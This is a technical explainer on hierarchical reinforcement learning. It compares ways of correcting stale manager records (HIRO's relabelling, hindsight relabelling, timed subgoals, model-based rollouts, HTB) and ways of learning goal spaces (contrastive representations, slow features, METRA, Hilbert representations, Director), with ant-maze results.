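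With the achieved displacement as its goal, the new worker would have ended at exactly the right point, but HIRO doesn't choose that goal because it scores goals by how well they reproduce the old actions, not the endpoint. No goal makes the new worker take a long step followed by a shorter one, so HIRO can at best split the error between the two actions. It also evaluates the second action at position 1, where the new worker would never be if its goal were 1.25.

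### How much does the correction help?

Nachum and colleagues published learning curves for HIRO without the correction. This version often did quite well, but the correction gave a significant benefit on Ant Push and Ant Fall, the two tasks in which the ant has to move a block.

They also tried training the worker alone for two million steps on random goals, then freezing it before training the manager, so that the manager's records couldn't go stale. This version did worse than HIRO on the harder navigation tasks, probably because those tasks need different skills at different stages, and a frozen worker can't learn new ones when the ant reaches a new part of the maze. It did clearly better than HIRO on Ant Gather, where the ant does much the same thing throughout.

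Nachum and colleagues took the Ant Gather result as a sign that their correction is still imperfect. That is plausible, but freezing the worker also removed its exploration noise, which makes the manager's task easier regardless of how good the correction is.

*Hierarchical Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Autonomous Maze Navigation of Mobile Robots* (2025) still uses this kind of relabelling. It picks the goal for which the current worker's actions are closest to the recorded ones.

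### Importance weighting

A standard statistical alternative leaves the record alone and changes how much it counts. The algorithm multiplies the learning target by the ratio of the probabilities of the recorded actions under the new and old workers:

$$w_t = \prod_{i=t}^{t+c-1} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid x_i, g_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid x_i, g_i)}$$

If the new worker is twice as likely to take those actions, the target gets twice the weight. The estimate is unbiased (correct on average), but Nachum and colleagues found that its variance was too high for it to work well in practice.

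A rough calculation shows why. In their experiments, each torque ranged from −30 to 30 and the exploration noise had a standard deviation of 1. Ten steps of eight torques make 80 numbers, each contributing a factor to the weight. If the new worker's choices differ from the old worker's by only 0.3 on every torque, the weights still average 1, but half of them are below 0.03 and their standard deviation is about 37. Most records would have almost no effect, and a few would dominate.

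Nachum and colleagues present relabelling as a way around this. If the algorithm can find a goal for which the weight is close to 1, it can use the record without weighting. Such a goal may not exist, as on the line, so relabelling loses the guarantee of being right on average, but it is much less noisy.

### Hindsight relabelling

HAC, which uses target-state goals, has a simpler label. In the two-level version listed in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (2018), the label is the state the worker reached. On the line, the record becomes "goal 1.5, endpoint 1.5".

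In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals*, Gürtler, Büchler and Martius (2021) proved that records relabelled this way stay consistent while the worker learns, if subgoals specify the full state. Every record then describes a worker that always reaches its subgoal, so it doesn't matter which worker produced the record.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout*, object that these labels fit the past worker rather than the current one, which makes the problem worse. The line example suggests a slightly different objection, that the label is wrong even for the old worker that produced the record, since that worker would stop at 1.125 if told to move by 1.5. The label is right for the new worker only because that worker is perfect. HIRO's correction does better when the worker hasn't changed. It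 leaves the record as it was, because the original goal then has zero error (ignoring exploration noise).

Hindsight relabelling therefore keeps the manager from learning the worker's limits. According to *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, it encourages the manager, by design, to propose the shortest path of subgoals found so far, whether or not the worker can follow it. HAC compensates by testing some subgoals. During a test, the worker acts without exploration noise, and the manager receives a penalty if the worker misses the subgoal. Gürtler and colleagues point out that these test records depend on the worker at the time of the test, so they too can become outdated as the worker changes.

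Replacing the subgoal with the endpoint also doesn't account for differences in the reward collected on the way. *Hierarchical Time-Aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) gives the example of two workers that reach the same place but collect rewards of 1 and 10, so their returns aren't interchangeable. HAC avoids this problem by using a reward of −1 until the agent succeeds and 0 when it does, and by requiring that the manager's reward not depend on the path. HIRO's ant gets a reward at every step for being close to the target, so its return depends on the path it takes.

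### When the world moves on its own

Hindsight relabelling also fails when part of the environment changes by itself. In Gürtler and colleagues' *Platforms* task, the agent has to set a platform moving at the right moment to be able to use it later. The agent can't directly control the platform, so it makes sense for subgoals to specify only the agent's own position.

Suppose a slow worker takes 20 steps to reach a ledge, and the platform has arrived by then. After more training, the worker reaches the ledge in 8 steps, while the platform is still far away. The relabelled records contain the same starting state and subgoal but end with the platform in different places. The manager can't learn the right timing until the worker stops getting faster.

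HAC's success rate on *Platforms* levelled off at around 40%. In some runs, HAC learned to solve the task and then got worse as the worker sped up. On a task in which a robot arm returns a tennis ball, HAC's performance declined after about 1.5 million steps.

Gürtler and colleagues' solution, HiTS, adds a time to each subgoal. The manager might specify "be at the ledge in 20 steps", and the worker keeps control for exactly 20 steps, regardless of how fast it can move. HiTS reached about 86% on *Platforms* and about 40% on the tennis task, although results varied a lot between runs. Adding only a clock time to HAC's subgoals made HAC worse. If the worker missed the deadline, it kept pursuing the expired subgoal until it ran out of actions.

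The proof for timed subgoals assumes that the agent has no influence on the rest of the environment. In the tennis task it does, but only when the racket touches the ball. The manager can set a subgoal for that moment, and the subgoal times moved closer to the moment of contact over the course of training.

This timing problem arises because HAC's worker returns control as soon as it reaches its subgoal. HIRO and FuN use a fixed horizon of ten steps, so the time covered by each manager record doesn't shrink as the worker improves. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the worker may still reach a door earlier within those ten steps.

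### Using a model of the environment

The algorithm could also update old records using a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. It could use the model to estimate where the current worker would end up with the original goal, then replace the old outcome with that estimate. Or it could use the model to estimate which goal would lead the current worker to the recorded outcome.

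Nachum and colleagues tried a very simple version that, much like FuN, assumes the worker ends up near where the manager sent it. In preliminary tests, it did no better than HIRO's correction. They did not try a full learned model, because learning one is often as hard as building an agent that plans with a model throughout.

GCMR, a method by Wang and colleagues, keeps HIRO's relabelling but changes the states at which it evaluates the current worker. HIRO uses the recorded states, which the current worker might never visit. GCMR gradually mixes in states that a trained model predicts for the current worker. The model consists of several neural networks that each predict the next state. The weight on the recorded state starts at 1 and falls by 5% per step, so with a ten-step horizon it is still 0.66 when GCMR evaluates the last action. Wang and colleagues decided against predicting the outcome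 of a whole subgoal because errors build up over many steps.

More realistic states don't necessarily lead to a better label. In a full simulation on the line, the new worker's first action would equal the candidate goal and its second would be 0. The candidate that best matches the recorded actions of 1 and 0.5 is therefore 1. With that goal, the new worker would stop at 1, which is farther from the recorded endpoint than HIRO's 1.25. The simulated states are correct, but the method still compares actions instead of endpoints.

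Wang and colleagues also found that relabelling produced goals outside the range of those in the replay buffer, which made training unstable. GCMR therefore moves each stored goal only a fixed distance towards its new label. In a large ant maze, performance fell when this distance was too small or too large. The complete system beat earlier methods on several tasks, but it also includes a penalty that keeps the worker's value estimates smooth and a term that steers the worker with the manager's values, so these results don't isolate the effect of the correction.

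Director avoids the problem because its manager learns from imagined experience with the current worker, rather than from old pairings of goals and outcomes. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* notes that this makes an off-policy correction unnecessary. Director still has a replay buffer, but it uses the recorded actions and images to train the world model. Old recordings remain usable for this because what an action does in a given state doesn't depend on which goal the worker was following.

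This removes the stale records but makes the manager depend on the model's accuracy. If the model wrongly predicts that the ant can squeeze through a gap, the manager will learn to send it there and keep doing so until real experience corrects the model.

### Learning the value of the original goal

Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping (HTB), Liu and Jing's method from October 2026, starts from a different objection to HIRO. When HIRO changes a label from 2 to 1.25, the record updates $Q(x, 1.25)$. The value of the manager's original choice, $Q(x, 2)$, gets no direct learning target. It may change indirectly, because one neural network estimates both values, but the manager may well issue the goal 2 again and needs a current estimate of its value.

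To see how often this happens, Liu and Jing examined 16 trained agents that used relabelling. On average, only 27.9% of the goals kept their original label.

HTB avoids this problem by learning from single steps. A record of one step contains a state $x$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $x'$, and it stays valid whatever goal the worker was following. The algorithm can therefore estimate the step's value under any goal.

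Let $V_k(x, g)$ be the expected return if the worker follows goal $g$ for $k$ more steps and the manager then chooses again. $Q_k(x, g, a)$ is the same, except that the worker's first action is $a$. For an episode that doesn't end at this step, the two are related by

$$Q_k(x, g, a) = \begin{cases} \mathbb{E}\big[r + V_{k-1}(x', g')\big] & \text{if } k > 1 \\ \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma V_c(x', g_{\text{new}})\big] & \text{if } k = 1 \end{cases}$$

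$$V_k(x, g) = Q_k\big(x, g, \mu(x, g)\big)$$

Here $g' = g + z - z'$ is the old goal adjusted to keep its destination fixed, and $g_{\text{new}}$ is the manager's next goal. With a horizon of ten, the fifth step updates $V_6$ using $V_5$. An ant with nine steps left to follow a bad goal is in a worse position than one about to get a new goal, so the value function needs the number of remaining steps to distinguish them.

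On the line, HTB can use the first recorded step without relabelling to learn $Q_2(0, 2, 1)$, the value of taking action 1 when the goal is 2. However, the new worker would take action 2, and the buffer may contain no example of that. HTB therefore has to estimate the effect of an untried action instead of the current effect of an old goal. This is easier because the answer doesn't change during training, but the network still has to generalise to the untried action.

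HTB tries to help the network by splitting its estimate into a value shared by all actions and a correction for the particular action, which can only lower the estimate. When training changes the shared value, the estimates for untried actions change too. Liu and Jing tested this idea with fixed policies on two tasks in which a robot arm reaches for a target. For actions left out of training, the average error was 19.29 on one task and 1.13 on the other, compared with 50.45 and 8.50 for a network that estimated $Q$ directly.

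HTB still uses relabelling. Its main version gives single-step learning a weight of 0.05 and multi-step learning a weight of 0.95. Multi-step learning adds up the actual rewards until the manager's next decision and normally uses HIRO-style labels. HTB applies it to the whole record and to the part from each later step to the end. In the line example, the second step alone has an action of 0.5, which a goal of 0.5 explains perfectly, and the new worker would also stop in the right place. Shorter stretches can therefore be easier to relabel correctly.

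### HTB's results

Liu and Jing compared HTB with their own version of HIRO on Ant Fall and Ant Push, with five runs per method. The table shows success rates at 10 million steps. The multi-step version leaves out single-step learning, and its scores are derived from the differences Liu and Jing report.

| Method | Ant Fall | Ant Push |
|---|---|---|
| HIRO, local version | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Multi-step only, with relabelling | 13.6% | 13.2% |
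| Multi-step only, without relabelling | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| HTB, with relabelling | 32.8% | 14.0% |
| HTB, without relabelling | 24.4% | 0.8% |

On Ant Fall, HTB beat HIRO by 23.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.8 to 39.2. Most of that gain disappears without single-step learning, which supports Liu and Jing's objection to HIRO. On Ant Push, the interval for HTB's advantage over HIRO includes zero. Single-step learning added almost nothing to the multi-step version there, so any improvement came from the multi-step part, which still relies on relabelling.

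HTB is also sensitive to how it estimates the value of the next state. The estimate normally includes the correction for the action the current worker would take there. Leaving out that correction reduced success on Ant Fall from 32.8% to zero.

On the robot-arm tasks, relabelling usually lowered the success rate. Liu and Jing compared versions with and without it in 64 settings, and the version without it had a higher average success rate in 60. In one task with a sparse reward, turning relabelling off raised HTB's success rate from 32.4% to 96.1%. The multi-step version without relabelling reached 95.4%, so single-step learning wasn't needed there either. For agents trained on this task, the single-step and multi-step updates also pointed in more similar directions without relabelling, with an average cosine of 0.84 compared with 0.31.

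These results fit the earlier finding that HIRO often does well without its correction. Whether relabelling helps seems to depend on the task and on the rest of the algorithm.

### The gap from HIRO's published score

HIRO's published success rates, 66% on Ant Fall and 92% on Ant Push, are far higher than those of Liu and Jing's version of HIRO. HTB's 32.8% on Ant Fall is also only about half of HIRO's published rate.

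Part of the gap comes from how the two papers measure success. Nachum and colleagues reported the best policy found at any point within 10 million steps, while Liu and Jing measured success at the end. An agent that learns the task and later gets worse would do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Luck also inflates the best score. HIRO was evaluated every 50,000 steps, over 50 episodes each time, so every run had 200 chances at a high score. A policy with a constant success rate of 50% would typically have a best score of nearly 70%.

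Luck of this kind couldn't explain the gap between 10% and 66%, so either HIRO's performance changed a lot during training or the two versions really differ. Liu and Jing's version is a separate implementation, which they say is not an exact reproduction. It shares its training procedure with HTB and uses a discount factor of 0.95 for the worker, where the original used 0.99. They don't establish which differences matter.

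The comparison is therefore reasonable evidence that HTB improves on HIRO's correction within Liu and Jing's setup. It doesn't show that HTB would beat the original HIRO. Showing that would require running HTB in the original code or first reproducing the published scores.

The theory behind HTB also holds only approximately on these two tasks. It assumes that the state contains everything that affects what happens next, but the ant doesn't observe the position of the movable block. The same step forward could take the ant to different places depending on where earlier behaviour had left the block.

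### What changes with a pure direction?

HIRO, HAC and HTB all use goals with a destination. A directional goal has no destination, so it doesn't need the rule that adjusts the goal after every step. The ant keeps the same direction for $c$ steps. HIRO's method of scoring candidates could still work if the candidates were directions instead of displacements.

However, relabelling can't correct for a change in speed. On a line, the only directions are left and right. Suppose the old worker, told to go right, reached 1.5, and the new worker would reach 3. "Right" is the best label for both, so relabelling leaves the record unchanged, and the manager keeps learning that "right" leads to 1.5. With displacement goals, the algorithm could change the label to a shorter distance. In a maze, relabelling could correct for an ant that used to veer off course, but not for one that used to be slow, and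 an ant's speed changes a great deal as it learns to walk.

Hindsight relabelling has a similar problem with directional goals. A perfect worker given a target state ends up at that state, but an instruction to head east doesn't specify how far a perfect worker should go. FuN's manager update already uses a kind of hindsight, because it turns the goal towards the direction in which the agent actually moved. If FuN applied this update to old records, the movement would still be sensible to learn from, but the return that followed would reflect the old worker's speed and the old manager's later goals.

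FuN complicates relabeling further because its worker acts on a sum of recent goals. No single goal explains the recorded actions, so the algorithm would have to relabel a whole sequence of goals together.

HTB's single-step learning looks better suited to directional goals, because it doesn't require finding a goal that explains the outcome. The direction would carry over unchanged to the next step, so $g'$ would equal $g$. This remains a prediction, because Liu and Jing's experiments all used goals with destinations.

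### What changes in a learned space?

If the goals are in a latent space, a stored goal also depends on the encoder that was in use when the manager issued it. The vector (3, 0) might have meant "east" at the time and mean "north-east" now. The worker's records then can't be safely reused either, because the worker's intrinsic reward depends on latent states.

The algorithm can repair some of this if the buffer stores the original states. It can pass $x_t$ and $x_{t+c}$ through the current encoder to recompute the achieved displacement, and recalculate the worker's rewards in the same way. The manager's original goal is harder to update because it may not correspond to any state the agent visited.

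HTB could avoid using old goals by evaluating each stored step under a goal that the current manager proposes. Liu and Jing tested this in a simplified version of HTB, with goals in fixed coordinates. Without relabelling, it lowered the average success rate by 25.6 percentage points on the robot-arm tasks and by 16.8 points on the mazes, compared with using the stored goals. The meaning of the stored goals did not change in those experiments, so there was nothing to gain from replacing them. When the encoder changes, the meaning of stored goals can change too, so new goals would have an advantage that could offset some of that loss.

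## What makes a latent direction correspond to something in the world?

FuN's encoder is trained only through the objectives of the manager and the worker. This doesn't guarantee that the latent space has a direction for every movement the agent might need. If the ant's target lies to the east in every early episode, an encoder that outputs only the ant's east-west position is good enough for predicting the return and choosing goals. If a later maze requires a detour to the north, the manager can't set northward movement as a goal, because walking north doesn't change $z$.

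Later in 2018, the four researchers who developed HIRO took up this problem in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018). They call a space learned this way under-defined, because some sub-tasks can't be expressed as goals in it. Using the whole state as the goal space loses nothing, but the manager then has to output a full set of joint readings, or an entire image, each time it directs the ant to move. To find a middle way, they asked how much return an agent loses when its manager has to set goals in a compressed space.

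### Measuring what a goal space leaves out

Write $\Psi(x, g)$ for the behaviour that the worker carries out over the next $c$ steps when it receives goal $g$ in state $x$. Here the goal is just a label that triggers a behaviour. An ideal manager could pick any behaviour it liked every $c$ steps, and $\pi^*$ is the resulting policy. A real manager can pick only behaviours that some goal triggers, and $\pi^*_{\text{hier}}$ is the best policy it can achieve that way. The sub-optimality is the largest gap between the two, over all starting states:

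$$\text{SubOpt}(\Psi) = \sup_{x} \; V^{\pi^*}(x) - V^{\pi^*_{\text{hier}}}(x)$$

For the encoder that records only east-west position, the gap is large wherever the ant needs to go north.

We can't compute this gap directly, since it involves two unknown optimal policies. Theorem 1 of the paper bounds it for the simplest case, $c = 1$. Suppose there is a function $h(x, a)$ that finds, for every action, a goal with nearly the same effect:

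$$\sup_{x, a} \; D_{\text{TV}}\big(P(x' \mid x, a)\, \big\|\, P(x' \mid x, \Psi(x, h(x, a)))\big) \le \epsilon$$

Then

$$\text{SubOpt}(\Psi) \le C\epsilon, \qquad C = \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2} R_{\max}$$

$D_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. If the manager can reproduce the effect of every action almost exactly, it loses little return. The worker may use a different action, as long as it leads to the same next state.

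When $\gamma = 0.99$, the constant $C$ is 19,800 $R_{\max}$, but the values of any two policies can differ by at most 200 $R_{\max}$. The bound is therefore informative only when $\epsilon$ is below about 0.01.

For longer horizons, $h$ takes a whole $c$-step behaviour $\pi$ as its input and compares the states at every step along the way. The condition becomes a weighted average of the total variation distances $\epsilon_k$ after $k$ steps:

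$$\sup_{x_t, \pi} \; \frac{1}{\bar w} \sum_{k=1}^{c} \gamma^{k-1} w_k\, \epsilon_k(x_t, \pi) \le \epsilon, \qquad C = \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma^c} R_{\max} \bar w$$

The weight $w_k$ is 1 for every step before the last and $1/(1-\gamma)$ for the last. The sum of the terms $\gamma^{k-1} w_k$, written $\bar w$, is $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $c = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the state after ten steps gets about 91% of the weight, because the manager's next decision starts from there. The constant drops to about 2,070 $R_{\max}$ because errors build up over a tenth as many decisions, and the bound becomes informative once $\epsilon$ is below about 0.1.

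However, the condition covers every ten-step behaviour, including useless ones. An ant can reach the same spot in two different states, with its left front leg raised or lowered. If goals specify only position, each goal triggers one behaviour, so the manager can't produce both poses. In a simulator without randomness, the total variation distance between the two outcomes is 1. Taken literally, the theorem therefore gives no guarantee for plain horizontal coordinates, which Nachum and colleagues treat as the ideal space for these tasks.

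Pure directions have the same limitation. If the worker always walks as far as it can in the direction it receives, no direction makes the ant stop. This matters if the ant has to wait on a particular spot, but not when the target is far away.

### From the bound to a training objective

So far, the encoder appears only indirectly, through its effect on the worker. To bring it in, Nachum and colleagues treat $h(x_t, \pi)$ as a point in latent space and use it to forecast where a behaviour leads:

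$$K(x_{t+k} \mid x_t, \pi) \;\propto\; \rho(x_{t+k})\, \exp\big(-D(\phi(x_{t+k}),\, h(x_t, \pi))\big)$$

$D$ is a distance in latent space and $\rho$ describes how common each state is. Under the forecast, a state is a likely outcome if it is common and its latent vector lies close to $h$. Nachum and colleagues measure the forecast's error with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for a perfect forecast and grows as the forecast gives less probability to the outcomes that occur. If the weighted average of this error is at most $\epsilon^2/8$ for every state and behaviour, the sub-optimality is again at most $C\epsilon$.

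This result also requires a worker that exactly maximises a modified intrinsic reward:

$$-D(\phi(x_{t+k}), g) + \log \rho(x_{t+k}) - \log P_\pi(x_{t+k} \mid x_t)$$

The distance term is standard. The other two make the worker match the whole forecast distribution instead of aiming for the single closest state. One favours states that are common anyway, and the other favours varied outcomes.

A good encoder is therefore one in which the results of behaviour are easy to forecast. Minimising the forecast error gives a contrastive loss, which pulls some latent vectors together and pushes others apart:

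$$\sum_{k=1}^{c} \gamma^{k-1} w_k \Big[ D\big(\phi(x_{t+k}), h_t\big) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x \sim \rho}\, e^{-D(\phi(\tilde x),\, h_t)} \Big]$$

Here $h_t$ is the prediction made from the starting state and the next $c$ actions, and $\tilde x$ is a random state from the replay buffer. The first term pulls the real outcome towards the prediction, and the second pushes random states away from it. With the first term alone, the encoder could minimise the loss by mapping every state to one point. With both terms, that encoder has a loss of $0 + \log 1 = 0$, while one that predicts the outcome exactly and keeps random states at a distance of 5 from the prediction has a lower loss of $0 + \log e^{-5} = -5$.

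The prediction $h_t$ is the current latent state plus a learned displacement. If the ant runs east for ten steps, the network has to predict how far and in which direction $z$ will move. This encourages the encoder to represent states so that actions move $z$ in regular ways, whereas a reconstruction loss would penalize errors in every detail of the state.

The trained agent differs from the one in the theorem in several ways:

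| In the theory | In the experiments |
|---|---|
| The error is small in the worst case, over all states | Training reduces the average error over states in the replay buffer |
| The condition covers every $c$-step behaviour | Training uses the sequences of $c$ actions that the agent happened to take |
| The worker exactly maximises the modified reward | The worker is a neural network that is still learning |
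| $\rho$ and $P_\pi$ are known | The algorithm estimates their contribution from $\phi$ and $h$ |
| The manager is the best possible | The manager is also still learning |

The change from worst case to average matters most. If the ant rarely visits a doorway that every successful route goes through, the encoder could fail to distinguish the doorway's two sides without raising the average loss much. Averaging also helps, because the encoder doesn't have to represent every leg pose. So the theorem led to a sensible loss, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained agent will perform well.

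### Testing the objective on the ant

Nachum and colleagues tested the loss on HIRO's Ant Maze, Ant Push and Ant Fall, and on two tasks in which the ant pushes a small block to a target. They also tested it on a version of the maze with a moving point in place of the ant. The encoder compressed each state to two numbers, and the manager issued displacements of up to 10 along each axis. In harder versions of some tasks, they replaced the ant's coordinates with an overhead image of 5 by 5 pixels, each as wide as a corridor.

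The experiments compared the learned space with the ant's true horizontal coordinates, the raw observation, an encoder trained end to end on the task, and two encoders trained to reconstruct observations. Each method had ten runs of 10 million steps. The results are median learning curves, so there are no exact success rates. Outside the simple point mazes, only the contrastive loss performed nearly as well as the true coordinates, and most of the alternatives made no progress.

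The end-to-end encoder's failure is the best evidence for the claim that task reward leaves the latent space under-defined, but it doesn't test FuN itself, because the agent used HIRO's training method and displacement goals.

When the ant walked through a U-shaped corridor, its path in the learned latent space traced the same U, even when the encoder received an overhead image instead of coordinates. The encoder also learned this shape from data collected with a manager that issued random goals, so it didn't need data from a successful agent. In the task where the ant pushes a block through a corridor, the encoder responded more strongly to the block's position than to the ant's for most of the episode, which suits a task whose reward depends on the block.

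Nachum and colleagues then froze an encoder trained on Ant Maze and used it in a maze with a different orientation and in Ant Push. New agents learned both tasks well. This is good evidence that the latent directions corresponded to movement in general rather than to one route.

The variational autoencoder, one of the reconstruction methods, did poorly because it has to reproduce the whole observation. Joint velocities vary a lot and take up much of its capacity, although they hardly matter for navigation. The contrastive loss is less affected by this problem, but it still depended on the designers' choice of two latent dimensions. All the tasks involved moving something to a place, and two dimensions are what it takes to specify a place on the floor.

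### Slow features

Another way to separate position from leg movement is by how quickly each changes. An ant's joints swing back and forth many times while its body crosses a room. LESSON, which Li and colleagues introduced in *Learning Subgoal Representations with Slow Dynamics* (2021), learns features that change slowly. It does this with a triplet loss while the agent trains, according to *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning* (2021).

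A triplet loss compares a starting point with one item that should be close to it and another that should be far away. For slow features, a simple version is

$$\lVert \phi(x_{t+1}) - \phi(x_t) \rVert + \max\big(0,\; m - \lVert \phi(x_{t+c}) - \phi(x_t) \rVert\big)$$

The first term penalises change over one step. The second requires states $c$ steps apart to differ by at least a margin $m$, which prevents the encoder from mapping everything to one point.

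Suppose the ant moves 0.1 units per step and one of its joints turns by 0.3 per step, returning to the same angle every ten steps. With $c = 10$ and $m = 1$, an encoder that outputs position has a loss of 0.1 + 0 = 0.1. An encoder that outputs the joint angle has a loss of 0.3 + 1 = 1.3, because the angle changes quickly but returns to its starting value after ten steps. Training would therefore favour the encoder that outputs position.

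Slow features aren't always useful. If the ant observes the time, an encoder that outputs a tenth of the step count also has a loss of 0.1, but no behaviour can move the ant backwards along that axis. The simple loss also doesn't constrain the distance between states more than $c$ steps apart, so the encoder could place the two ends of a long corridor next to each other.

Even a good latent space doesn't help the manager find a reward it has never seen. *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning* reports that LESSON could not solve the tasks with sparse rewards, and attributes this to LESSON's manager having no bonus for exploring.

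### Distance measured in steps

LSD, the skill-discovery method with the inner-product reward, requires two states to be no farther apart in latent space than they are in the raw state space. This works when the state is a list of joint readings and coordinates, but it works badly for camera images, where a small turn of the camera changes almost every pixel and a walk down a plain corridor may change very few.

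In METRA, Park and colleagues replaced the distance between raw states with the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one to the other. This number doesn't depend on whether the agent sees coordinates or pixels.

METRA addresses the weakness that left DIAYN's ant posing in place. Methods like DIAYN maximise the mutual information between states and the vector $g$, which measures how well we could guess $g$ from the state but not how far apart the states are. METRA instead maximises a Wasserstein dependency measure. It compares real pairs of states and directions with randomly matched pairs, and measures how far the states would have to move to turn one set into the other. If "east" and "west" lead to places 100 steps apart, the measure is much larger than if they lead to neighbouring poses.

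A standard result turns this into a search for a function $f(x, g)$ that scores real pairs as high as possible compared with random pairs, without changing faster than the distance allows. Park and colleagues simplify the search by setting $f(x, g) = \phi(x) \cdot g$ and looking only at the last state of each episode. If the directions average out to zero, the score of the random pairs disappears. The final score then splits into one reward per step, which gives

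$$\max_{\pi, \phi} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \big(\phi(x_{t+1}) - \phi(x_t)\big) \cdot g\Big] \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert \le 1$$

for all states $x$ and $x'$ that are one step apart. This short-range constraint is enough to limit every distance in the space. If the ant needs 20 steps to reach a place, its latent path consists of 20 pieces of length 1 at most, so the straight line between the ends can't be longer than 20.

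During training, the encoder minimises

$$-\big(\phi(x') - \phi(x)\big) \cdot g \;-\; \lambda \min\big(\delta,\; 1 - \lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert^2\big)$$

where $\delta$ is a small constant. The algorithm raises the weight $\lambda$ when latent steps are longer than 1, so violations become more expensive.

The encoder has few dimensions and gets the most reward from encoding whatever takes longest to traverse. The ant can change its leg pose in a few steps, so pose can only account for a small latent distance, while a long corridor can account for a large one. The encoder therefore tends to use its few dimensions for position.

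Park and colleagues tested METRA against 11 earlier methods on two robots with state readings and three environments with camera images. It was the only method that learned from images to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid in many directions. LSD learned to walk from state readings but failed on the image tasks. The floors in the image tasks had colour gradients from which METRA could infer the robot's location.

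The directions were also useful as goals. When Park and colleagues froze the worker and trained a manager to choose its vectors, METRA was best or close to best on all five tasks, compared with other skill-discovery methods. It could even reach a target without a manager, by pointing the worker along the latent line to it:

$$g = \frac{\phi(x_{\text{target}}) - \phi(x)}{\lVert \phi(x_{\text{target}}) - \phi(x) \rVert}$$

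On five goal-reaching tasks, METRA beat LEXA, which trains a separate policy for reaching target states. These results are the clearest sign that directions can work well in a learned space. They don't show that directions are better than target states, because METRA and LEXA also learned different representations and explored differently.

### When is the latent line the right way to go?

METRA's constraint only prevents latent distances from being too large. *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations* (2024) trains the encoder so that the latent distance between states $x$ and $y$ approximates the minimum number of steps from one to the other, $d^*(x, y) \approx \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(y) \rVert$. The worker again earns reward for moving along the line to its target in latent space.

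The paper includes a theorem about when this gives the best action in an environment without randomness. Suppose that, at the current state and its immediate neighbours, the latent distance to the target is wrong by at most $\varepsilon_e$. Suppose too that the best available step lands within $\varepsilon_d$ of the ideal latent point, one unit along the line. We can then follow the errors through. The current latent distance exceeds the true one by at most $\varepsilon_e$, the ideal step reduces it by 1, the actual step misses by at most $\varepsilon_d$, and converting back to steps adds another $\varepsilon_e$:

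$$d^*(x', y) \le d^*(x, y) - 1 + 2\varepsilon_e + \varepsilon_d$$

Step counts are whole numbers, so if $2\varepsilon_e + \varepsilon_d$ is less than 1, the action must bring the agent a full step closer, which is the most any action can do. But the allowed error is less than one step however far away the target is. If the target is 200 steps away, a 1% error in the distance is two steps, which is too large for this guarantee.

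Ordinary distances are also symmetric, while the number of steps between two places often depends on the direction of travel. If the ant can drop off a ledge in 2 steps but needs 50 to climb back, METRA has to keep the top and bottom within 2 units of each other in the latent space. Their latent distance therefore gives the manager no indication that the climb is long.

Two papers from 2026 try to represent this difference. In *Hitting Time Isomorphism for Multi-Stage Planning with Foundation Policies* (2026), the expected number of steps from $x$ to $y$ is an inner product:

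$$V(x, y) = \big(\phi(y) - \phi(x)\big) \cdot \omega_y$$

The vector $\omega_y$ is specific to the target, so the distance from $y$ back to $x$ uses a different vector and can differ from the distance from $x$ to $y$. The formula assumes that latent states change approximately linearly. On six offline benchmarks, this distance and a planner that links places in a graph each improved performance.

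*Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control* (2026) compares such distances with the number of recorded steps between states. On PushT, a block-pushing task, the learned distance rose with the number of steps over gaps of 1 to 100, with a rank correlation of 0.845. For long gaps, the distance no longer matched the number of steps. A recorded step reduced the distance to the target in only 81% of sampled cases, but the recorded steps weren't necessarily the best ones, so this figure doesn't directly measure the encoder's error.

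### Director's world model

Director, the 2022 agent with the max-cosine reward, doesn't try to make latent distances match steps. It learns its latent states by predicting the world. In the notation used here, its loss is

$$\sum_t \; \beta\, \text{KL}\big[p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, x_t)\, \big\|\, q(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big] + \lVert \text{rec}(z_t) - x_t \rVert^2 + \big(\text{rew}(z_{t+1}) - r_t\big)^2$$

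The distribution $p$ infers the latent state from the new image $x_t$, while $q$ predicts it before the image arrives. The KL term pushes the two to agree, which makes latent states predictable. The other terms make it possible to reconstruct the image and predict the reward, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL term relative to the others.

A manager that chose all 1,024 latent numbers freely could easily output a vector that matches no real situation. Director therefore compresses latent states into codes with a goal autoencoder, which it trains with

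$$\lVert \text{dec}(k) - z_t \rVert^2 + \beta\, \text{KL}\big[\text{enc}(k \mid z_t)\, \big\|\, \text{uniform}\big]$$

Each code $k$ consists of eight choices with eight options each, which gives about 16.8 million possible codes. The first term of the loss trains the decoder to recover the latent state from its code, and the second encourages the encoder to use all the codes. The decoded target should therefore resemble something in the agent's experience, whichever code the manager picks.

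Director also uses the autoencoder to detect new situations. The autoencoder reconstructs familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly, so Director gives the manager a bonus equal to the reconstruction error.

*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* reports that Director learned to reach the goal in all four ant mazes. A flat agent with the same kind of world model solved only the smallest maze, and a flat agent with an exploration bonus solved none reliably because its ant kept flipping over. Director also solved all four versions of a puzzle in which the agent has to step on three to six coloured pads in the right order.

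In one ablation of Director, the manager chose the 1,024 numbers directly, and the agent still did surprisingly well in some environments but failed where rewards were sparser. In another, the manager had no exploration bonus, and the agent failed in the ant maze. Director's success therefore depends partly on good exploration, not only on the latent space.

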